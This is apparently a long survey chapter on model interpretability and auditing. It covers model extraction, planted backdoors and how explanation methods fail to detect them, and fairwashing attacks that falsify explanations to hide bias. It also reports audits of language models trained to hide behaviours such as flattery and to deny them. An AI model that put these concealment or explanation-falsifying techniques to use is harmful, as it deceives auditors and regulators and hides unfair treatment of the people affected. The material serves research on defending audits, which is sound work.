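If readability helps attackers as well as inspectors, the owner might keep the model secret. Rudin doubts that this risk generally justifies secrecy. If people can game a published score, she argues, its designers probably chose the wrong measurements. A good credit score should improve only when the person becomes more creditworthy, so publishing the formula would encourage useful changes.

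This reasoning works less well for malware. An attacker can add a harmless function that is common in benign apps to a malicious app, which lowers its score without making it safer. A published list of weights would show which functions to add. Keeping the weights secret therefore has some value, but it probably only delays attackers who can query the detector.

Secrecy also makes it harder for honest critics to check a model. COMPAS appears to be simple enough to understand, but its owner does not publish the formula. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own formula to the scores and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin thinks this may be wrong, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, but outsiders cannot read the formula to find out.

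Attackers can also use queries to train a substitute for a secret model, which is called model extraction, either to prepare adversarial examples or to steal a company's work. Explanations make copying faster because they reveal more than a single answer. If a bank tells one applicant that it rejects everyone with an income below $5,000, the attacker learns the answer for all those people at once.

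Accurate explanations are the most useful to a copier, so interpretable models are especially exposed. Yet lenders can't simply refuse to explain themselves, since US law entitles rejected applicants to a specific reason. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, propose that companies keep a rule-based model secret but give a true explanation for each rejection. Their method narrows the explanation as follows:

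1. Find a rule in the model that the applicant meets, such as "income below $5,000".
2. Add a few other conditions that are also true of the applicant, such as "aged 20 or under".
3. Choose those conditions so that the combined explanation covers as few people in the company's data as possible.
4. Reuse an earlier explanation whenever it fits a new applicant.

Everyone who meets the longer description would be rejected, so the explanation never gives a false prediction. Finding the best conditions can take a long time, but a method that adds one condition at a time usually took less than a tenth of a second. It is guaranteed to exclude at least 63% as many people as the best choice would.

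Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets against attackers who could make 2,000 queries. On two of them, the attackers' copies were usually less accurate than when the bank revealed the original rule, and sometimes the explanations barely helped the attackers. The benefit was less clear on the third. For comparison, explanations from LIME, a popular post-hoc method, would have wrongly rejected 3.3% to 19.8% of the applicants the model accepts.

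The harm falls on the applicant. A 19-year-old who reads "income below $5,000 and aged 20 or under" may conclude that age played a part and wait two years to apply again, although the model never used age. Zhong and colleagues reply that the bank could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone else, without changing any decision. The explanation would then be accurate for the rewritten model, but it would still contain the kind of unnecessary condition that *No silver bullet* warns about.

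Zhong and colleagues accept that nothing fully protects a model from someone who can make enough queries. Their method also does not stop someone who can alter the stored rules. If the bank keeps those rules secret, only its own staff or an auditor who has agreed to keep the model confidential can check them for a suspicious threshold.

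## What explanation methods detect when a flaw is planted

An auditor can look for a suspicious threshold in a rule list, but a deep network has no such list, so people often check it with post-hoc explanations. An explanation used this way is a detector, and it should reveal flaws without raising false alarms. Nobody has a full list of the flaws in a real model, so researchers plant flaws and test whether the explanations reveal them. In these tests, nobody tries to falsify the explanations.

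### What each family computes

Gradient attributions use the same kind of gradient that an attacker does. The plain version scores each input number by how fast a logit changes with it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several variants. One multiplies the gradient by the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, then multiplies by the difference between the real image and the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the ReLUs, and GradCAM makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer.

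LIME and SHAP don't need gradients. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a weighted sum of the input's features to the outputs. This sum approximates the model near that input, and its weights are the explanation. SHAP replaces different combinations of features with baseline values and scores each feature by its average effect on the output.

For the mole with a width of 1.5 and a border measurement of 1.4, the margin is 2x₁ + x₂ − 4 and the scores are:

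| Method | Width | Border |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| SHAP, baseline moles averaging (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Feature visualization, which needs no particular input, adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron or logit. The resulting image gives some idea of what that unit responds to. Circuit analysis examines the numbers passed between layers. Researchers may translate these numbers into more readable features, or remove one internal connection and measure how the output changes.

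Attributions score inputs, not parameters, so they can reveal a tampered weight only through its effect on how the model handles the input being explained. In the earlier attack on robustness, the mole classifier had a third measurement, x₃, that was zero for every ordinary mole, and the attacker raised its weight from 0 to 20. Gradient × input gives x₃ a score of 20 × 0 = 0, so the explanation of every ordinary mole stays the same. Integrated Gradients and SHAP also give it zero if x₃ is zero in the baseline. The plain gradient rises to 20, but the attacker could keep it at 0 for ordinary moles by passing x₃ through ReLU(x₃ − 1), which is flat until x₃ exceeds 1. The attributions for ordinary inputs would then be the same with or without the backdoor.

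### Watermarks

In the best-known success of attribution, from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method closely related to gradient × input, to a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. *RoentMod* (2025) reports that heat maps have also exposed visible shortcuts in medical models, although experts must review large sets of maps by hand.

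*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test images tend to contain the same misleading patterns as the training images, so test accuracy often doesn't reveal such shortcuts. But a list of successes doesn't show how often an explanation method highlights a watermark that the model does not use as a shortcut.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained some classifiers with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, others with it on half of each, and others with no watermarks. The first group learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time when the watermark still indicated the class, but 79% of the time when it was equally common in dogs and cats.

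All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of an average pixel, however the classifier had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this score. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which does not use the classifier, produced similar maps.

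Some of the highlighting may have been correct. A classifier that has never seen a watermark may be confused by one, and a classifier trained with watermarks on half of each class may learn to subtract them from the picture. But an auditor needs to know whether a classifier uses the watermark as a shortcut, and the maps barely distinguished the classifiers that did from those that didn't. Lapuschkin and colleagues also knew that the watermark appeared more often in some classes than in others, and without that knowledge their heat map would have been weak evidence.

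### Scrambled weights

If someone destroys everything a network has learned, an explanation of the network should change. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the saliency maps from before and after. The maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed even when the whole network was random.

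Maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input lost their pattern of positive and negative scores almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of a bird stayed visible for much longer. Both methods multiply by the input, which makes the image itself show up in the map, so a person could easily mistake a randomized network's map for a sensible explanation.

A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Several explanation methods still highlighted the strokes of handwritten digits as though they were the reason for the prediction.

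An explanation map that stays the same after every weight has been replaced is very unlikely to reveal one flipped bit. A map that does change has met only a minimum requirement, and the results of this test depend partly on the data. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites work by Yona and Greenfeld that warns against comparing methods by this test alone.

### Cues the user does not know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a planted cue, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the cue moved more than 85% of other images into the cue's class, and as clean if no cue moved more than 10%.

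They then compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their similarity scale, 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar. The plain gradient scored:

| Task | Flawed classifier | Clean classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether the classifier relied on it or ignored it. For the dogs, the clean classifier's maps matched the tag slightly better. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. This is a concern for medical images because networks can use cues that people do not readily see, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes.

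Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues. These are the median ratings of the flawed classifier, where 1 means "definitely not" and 5 means "definitely":

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
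| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the flawed classifier but did not lead them to reject it. Some of this was general caution, since people who saw influential training examples also gave the clean classifier a 3 instead of a 4. Only TCAV combined with a warning produced a clear rejection. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so someone must suspect the cue before the method can test for it.

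*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may help detect unknown cues. Its evaluation compares explanations of flawed and clean models, but an auditor rarely has a clean version of the same model.

### Planted backdoors

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They chose triggers that people could easily recognise:

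| Kind of trigger | Example | Success on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch added to the image | A smiley face makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | A jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | A fork makes the image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

The first test used 100 images that already contained patch triggers, and measured how well the maps from sixteen attribution methods matched the patch's location. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods beat the edge detector on average, but only modestly. A real auditor would have a harder task, because clean photographs don't contain the trigger.

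Methods that generate images can work without examples that contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine, including several forms of feature visualization, using each to produce images that the network would assign to the attacker's class. They then showed the images to 1,000 people, in groups of 100, and had them try to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods, which came from research on adversarial attacks, did much better than that, but none helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers.

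Even these results may overstate how well the methods would work in a real audit. The researchers gave each method the class the attacker had chosen, and participants only had to recognise the trigger in a list. An auditor would have to examine 1,000 classes and identify the trigger without a list. Backdoors also tend to create unusually strong associations, so accidental flaws may be harder to find.

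### Why some attributions can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some widely used attributions cannot guarantee correct answers about how a model behaves near an input. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output on the baseline.
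- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function and baseline.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a model's only input is the brightness of a hospital tag, x. The baseline is x = 0, meaning no tag, and the image to be explained has x = 1. Three models have these outputs, joined by straight lines that continue past x = 1:

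| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a slightly brighter tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Output falls |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is zero for all three models. Someone who sees only that score cannot tell whether the model uses the tag, or in which direction. The plain gradient at x = 1 is 2, −2 and 0, so it distinguishes them.

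The theorem generalises this to any test that uses only the attribution to choose between two kinds of behaviour near an input. Let sensitivity be the test's lowest probability of raising an alarm on any flawed model, and specificity its lowest probability of staying silent on any sound one. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A test guaranteed to catch any flawed model at least 90% of the time would also raise a false alarm on some sound model at least 90% of the time. Flagging each model at random with 90% probability achieves the same trade-off.

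The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range around the input that the user is asking about, and the possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way within that range and vary freely outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and their attributions are correct, as in the mole example. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete, but the gradient describes only very small changes to the input.

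This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested the methods on them. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at predicting whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five datasets of tabular measurements, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image tests scored individual pixels, though, so they don't show that a bright region covering a whole tag is equally uninformative.

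*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful to the model and stable. For example, if two measurements nearly always rise together, equally accurate models can rely on either one, and a faithful ranking may change each time someone retrains the model. A changed ranking after an update is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

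A more direct approach is to change the suspect feature and run the model again, as occlusion does. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough such queries will detect whether the model is sensitive to the feature, if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 queries detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works best when the auditor already suspects a particular feature.

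*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies this idea to a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs. An image generator produces a version of a patient's X-ray as if taken from a different view, and the auditor checks whether the diagnosis changes. This can expose a shortcut even when the test set has the same bias as the training set. Adding such images to the training data reduced the rate of changed diagnoses from 0.593 to 0.115 under the strongest bias. But the auditor still has to suspect that the classifier relies on the view, and the generator must not change anything else that matters to the diagnosis.

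### Looking inside the network

Tools that analyze a network's internal activations might reveal flaws that attribution methods miss. Many use sparse autoencoders to break a layer's output into features. A language model then writes a label for each feature, and researchers score how well the label predicts when the feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-weights test on these tools in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many cases, features from random models received label scores similar to those from trained models. The random models' features tended to respond to single words or word fragments, while the trained models' features became more abstract in later layers. A high label score alone therefore doesn't show that a tool has found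 something the model learned. However, *SAEBench* (2025) found that most measures based on known concepts did distinguish a trained model from a random one.

Planted flaws provide a more practical test. In a 2025 exercise, three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this exercise to 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

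Using ordinary chat alone, the investigator made at least one correct guess about the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which made the model complete many automatically generated texts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. On one easier group of models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points, partly because irrelevant output misled the investigator.

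The internal tools did have some clear successes. In one model whose answers were sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers, raised it to 14. Two of the prompting tools, which don't use the model's internals, reached 15.

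In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools for inspecting a model's internals on flaws that nobody had planted. For example, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. An AI predictor had to judge in advance whether edits like this would change the model's behaviour.

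None of the three tools, which included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, improved the predictions beyond what the predictor could work out from the conversation. This held for two target models and three families of predictor. One tool's output often mentioned both the cue and the behaviour, but described the cue as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The result is more convincing because Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles. This result suggests that success with planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones, at least in language models.

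### Scoring parameters instead of inputs

Circuit analysis can also score a network's connections, which makes it more relevant to altered weights. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested such scores on a network modelled on the fruit fly's visual system. The network has only 604 adjustable connection strengths, so Dhawan could remove each one in turn, measure the true effect, and compare it with a quick estimate based on gradients.

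The estimates were good when they were designed for the exact kind of change being made. When a connection's signal was replaced with its average, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.87. For the same change, an estimate designed for deleting the signal had a correlation of only 0.13. Across all the comparisons, between 44% and 66% of the 20 connections ranked highest were among the 20 most influential.

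Knowing each connection's individual effect was not enough to explain the network's behaviour. When Dhawan kept only the most influential connections and removed the rest, reproducing the network's responses typically took 320 of the 604. Results also varied between trained copies, and a search for a small group of cell types that preserved the network's sensitivity to direction succeeded in 25 of 50 copies.

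Scores like these help both defenders and attackers. The gradient that estimates the effect of removing a connection also estimates the effect of flipping a bit, and gradient-ranked attacks use it to choose their targets. An owner can use the same ranking to decide which bits to protect, but not to tell whether someone has already changed them, because the scores measure how influential a weight is, not whether it is correct.

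An imperfect ranking is also more useful to an attacker than to a defender. In Dhawan's best case, protecting the 20 highest-ranked connections would leave about seven of the 20 most influential ones exposed. An attacker needs only one influential connection, and about two thirds of those on the same list would qualify.

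## How changed parameters can falsify an explanation

A dishonest supplier may have reason to make a model's explanations misleading. A bank whose loan model penalises women, for example, might have to show a regulator which features the model relies on. If the bank can change the explanations while keeping the decisions the same, it can pass the inspection without fixing the bias, a practice often called fairwashing.

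### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are equal in all real data, and its output is x₁. An attacker replaces it with

x₁ + k(x₂ − x₁).

On real data the bracket is zero, so the output is still x₁ and every accuracy test gives the same result. But the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1 − k, k):

| k | Gradient | Change in output if x₂ alone rises by 0.01 |
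|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0.01 |
| 100 | (−99, 100) | 1 |

At k = 1, all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂, and the altered model is no more fragile than the original. At k = 100, a tiny error in x₂ changes the output by 1. An attacker who changes k to falsify the explanation can therefore also make the model fragile, but only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, and the real data contains no such inputs.

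To see where this freedom comes from, split the gradient into two parts:

(1 − k, k) = (0.5, 0.5) + (k − 0.5) × (−1, 1).

The part (0.5, 0.5) points in the direction in which real data vary, so the outputs on real data determine it. The rest is perpendicular to that direction, where there are no data, so the attacker can make it as large as they like.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, apply this to a loan model. The model gives gender a weight of 0.9, with men coded as 1 and women as −1, and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score, which is zero for every real applicant. For a woman with an income of 1 in the model's units, gradient × input gives:

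| Input | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Taxes | not used | −400 |
| Total score | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Her score is negative under both models, so she does not get the loan. Gender still contributes −0.9, but this now looks negligible beside the financial features. An auditor who knew that taxes depend on income could add their contributions and get 0.1 again. The altered model is also very fragile. If she understated her taxes by 0.001, her score would rise by 1 and she would get the loan.

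Anders and colleagues prove a general version for data that vary in only d directions within a space of D dimensions. For any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier with the same outputs on all the data but with explanations close to the target. If the scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D. This limit is weak in the two-input example, where d/D is 1/2, but it would be about 0.01 for photographs made of 3,072 numbers if they varied in only 30 directions. The proof covers the plain gradient, gradient × input and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It shows that such a classifier exists, but not that an attacker can find it by training a real network.

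### Retraining image classifiers

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already found such networks by experiment. They retrained three ImageNet classifiers to minimise the usual classification loss plus a penalty that was small when the explanation looked the way they wanted. They then measured how often this worked on 10,000 photographs that they had not used in training:

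| Intended change | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the edge of the image | GradCAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Hide the most important pixels | GradCAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Move the centre of the highlighted area | GradCAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |

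The researchers chose the thresholds for success themselves, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. They also tried to swap the explanations for two classes in pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine. This worked about 95% of the time for LRP on VGG19 but almost never on DenseNet121. Across all the attacks, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

The new explanations could have been correct if retraining had changed what the networks relied on. Heo and colleagues tested this on one altered DenseNet121 by disturbing pixels in the order of importance given by an explanation. The altered network's score fell just as the original's did when they used the ranking from the original network's explanation. With the ranking from the altered network's own explanation, its score fell less than when they disturbed pixels at random. The altered network was therefore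 still relying on the same parts of the image, and its new explanation was false.

GradCAM had passed the earlier test with randomized weights, so passing that test does not protect a method from deliberate manipulation. Adversarial training did not prevent the attack, and adding random noise to the altered weights did not undo it.

Anders and colleagues used a similar method to make explanations show the number 42, whatever the image. On three sets of small images, the altered explanations had a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network produced false explanations with the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

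### Projecting explanations onto realistic data

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the explanation that the attacker controls. They estimate the directions in which real data vary around an input and keep only the part of the explanation along those directions. In the two-input example, this gives (0.5, 0.5) for every value of k. This is reasonable, because no one can tell from real data which of the two inputs the model uses. For the altered loan model, the projected gradient is 0.9 for gender, about 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, so gender is again the most important feature.

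The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and trained the network to falsify the projected explanations directly. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the projected explanations were considerably harder to falsify than ordinary ones.

The difficulty is finding the right directions. For simple images, the researchers fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 photographs were too far apart for this, so the researchers trained a separate network to learn the directions. Training took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expect ImageNet to be much harder.

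Projection also discards information that a safety inspector needs. The original two-input model and the altered one with k = 100 have the same projected explanation, (0.5, 0.5), although the altered model is far more fragile. An inspector would have to test for fragility separately.

### Separating test inputs from real people

Many of the altered copies of an input that LIME and SHAP give to the model are unrealistic. LIME adds random noise to each feature, for instance, so a person whose race the data record as 1 might become 1.6. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this with a model made of three parts:

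- a biased classifier, which decides purely by race or gender
- a harmless classifier, which uses an unrelated feature
- a detector, which sends realistic inputs to the biased classifier and everything else to the harmless one.

Real people get biased decisions, while the explanation method mostly measures the harmless classifier. In one example from the COMPAS data on defendants, LIME's score for race changed from −0.42 to 0, and the score for the unrelated feature changed from 0 to 0.42. This table shows how often the attack moved a method's top ranking away from race or gender:

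| Data | Hidden feature | LIME | SHAP | Decisions unchanged in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates in US communities | Racial makeup | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME did not change any decisions in the test data. The attack on SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of them, because the detector sometimes mistook real people for SHAP's artificial inputs. SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless classifier used two features instead of one. SHAP scores must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several features.

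This attack hides bias from explanation methods, but a direct check of the decisions can still reveal it. The biased COMPAS classifier gives one answer to every African American defendant and the other to everyone else. A regulator with real cases could find this by counting decisions by race. A weaker bias would be harder to distinguish from legitimate differences between groups, and an individual customer has few cases to compare. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes experiments in which users of a remote service would have needed an impractically large number of queries to detect a manipulated explanation.

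Another defense is to make the altered copies more realistic. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) replaces LIME's noise with samples from a model trained to imitate the data. Its experiments include an attacker who has full access to that model and can train a new detector on its samples. This test is important because such an attacker could exploit any remaining difference between the samples and real cases. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) instead looks for signs that a model is treating the altered copies differently from real cases. It reports that this can detect the attack and recover the hidden features.

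### Explanations that change only with a trigger

The attacks described so far falsify explanations for ordinary inputs, which an auditor may check. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) describes an attack that falsifies explanations only when a trigger is present. With an ordinary backdoor, a heat map often highlights the trigger as the reason for the prediction. This attack changes the prediction but keeps the explanation the image would have had without the trigger.

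The test used a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.9% accuracy. The trigger, a white square with a black border, covered 1.6% of the image. The attack changed the prediction on at least 99.8% of triggered images, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 90.9% and 91.9%.

The attack also defeated SentiNet, a defence that cuts out the region GradCAM highlights and pastes it onto clean images. If the clean images then change class, the region probably contains a trigger. For ordinary backdoors, SentiNet distinguished triggered images from clean ones at least 97% of the time. When the attack kept the trigger out of the heat map, SentiNet cut out the wrong region and its accuracy fell to 66.4% at best, compared with 50% for guessing.

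Noppel and colleagues also attacked a detector of malicious Android apps. The trigger was a set of ten web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it works. Every malicious app with the trigger passed as harmless, and the explanation's top ten features were almost all ones the attackers had chosen because they are common in harmless apps. An analyst who doubted the verdict would find an explanation that supported it. On apps without the trigger, the detector had nearly the same overall score as before, though it raised more false alarms.

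*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) later extended this work to explanation methods that can only query the model.

### A penguin in place of a rifle

Changed parameters can also falsify feature visualization, even though it does not depend on any particular input. The method usually starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image in the direction of the gradient. The intermediate images look nothing like photographs, so an attacker can alter the network's response to them without much effect on its performance on ordinary inputs.

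In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) retrain the network so that, everywhere between the starting noise and a chosen picture, the gradient points towards that picture. Each step then covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If the fraction is 10%, only about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second term in the training objective keeps the network's responses to real photographs close to what they were before retraining. They prove that this works for the simplest form of feature visualization, and their experiments include more elaborate forms.

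In the main example, someone has trained a weapon detector to classify assault rifles as harmless. Before the attack, a visualization of the relevant feature shows a rifle, so an auditor who saw that this feature counted against the "weapon" class would discover the problem. After the attack, the visualization shows a penguin. The feature still responds to rifles exactly as well as before, and the detector still recognises 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%.

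The attack doesn't always produce such a clear picture. When the researchers tried to make the "wolf spider" unit in a ResNet-50 show a Dalmatian with a tennis ball, the resulting image had the dog's eyes and spotted fur and the ball's green color, but not the whole scene. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. Larger networks were easier to manipulate without obvious damage. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, the narrowest lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of accuracy, and the widest between 2 and 5.

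Bareeva and colleagues suggest checking which real photographs activate a feature most. The 100 photographs that most activated the rifle feature included no penguins. This check works because their attack is designed to preserve the responses to real photographs. They did not test the check against an attacker who also tries to change the ranking of real photographs, although they cite earlier work by Nanfack and colleagues showing that retraining can do this.

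### Changing the image and the role of curvature

An attacker who cannot change the parameters may still be able to distort an explanation by changing the input. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely noticeable changes to photographs so that the explanation matched one from a completely different picture. A photograph of a dog, for example, could have the heat map of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16 with 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically differed by only about 0.001.

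This attack affects only the altered image, while a change to the parameters can falsify the explanation of every image. The attack also depends on a different property of the network, the curvature of the surface formed by all inputs that give the same output as the original photograph. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so a short move along it changes the gradient's direction greatly if the surface bends sharply, but not at all if it is flat.

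For example, a circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, and moving a distance s around it turns the perpendicular by s/r radians. A move of 0.05 turns it by about 29° if the radius is 0.1, but by only 0.3° if the radius is 10.

For smooth networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

change in explanation ≤ largest curvature × distance moved along the surface.

Here the explanation is the gradient scaled to a length of 1. Two points can be much farther apart along a winding surface than in a straight line, so two almost identical images can have very different explanations.

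In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore calculate explanations with a smooth substitute for ReLU,

softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)).

The limit on the curvature is proportional to β, so a smaller β gives more stable explanations. The original network still makes the predictions. The method is closely related to SmoothGrad but needs only one calculation, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

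Smoothing recovered the original explanations from the manipulated images. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed explanation. Even then, explanations from both smoothing methods were substantially more robust than unsmoothed ones.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, argue that smoothing is not enough and propose a change to training. They move each training image at right angles to its explanation and train the network to give the same output there, which makes the gradient less likely to change direction. On FashionMNIST, when an attacker could change the image by up to 0.08, the correlation between the pixel rankings before and after the attack was 0.69 for networks trained this way and 0.54 for networks that only used softplus. The attacks used the defended networks' gradients, so the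 test did not assume that the attacker was unaware of the defence. This defence requires an honest developer, since a dishonest one could leave it out.

Smoothing offers less protection against altered parameters. The altered two-input model, x₁ + k(x₂ − x₁), has no curvature, so averaging its gradient over noisy copies of an input still gives (1 − k, k). Heo and colleagues, however, found SmoothGrad harder to fool in a real network. Producing a convincing false map lowered VGG19's top-5 accuracy by about 10 percentage points. But they had trained the network to falsify the plain gradient, so an attacker who targeted SmoothGrad directly might do better.

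### Combining several methods

Comparing several explanation methods might expose an attack that fools only one. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) averages the maps from different methods to defend against altered inputs, on the grounds that these attacks often fail to transfer between methods. However, it acknowledges, citing Heo and colleagues, that altered weights can fool all the methods it considers.

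Their results varied more than that across explanation methods. When they trained VGG19 to highlight the edge of the image under GradCAM, the attack worked 89.2% of the time on GradCAM, but only 5.8% on LRP and never on the plain gradient. Noppel and colleagues also found that their attacks did not reliably transfer between explanation methods, and the models that Slack and colleagues designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

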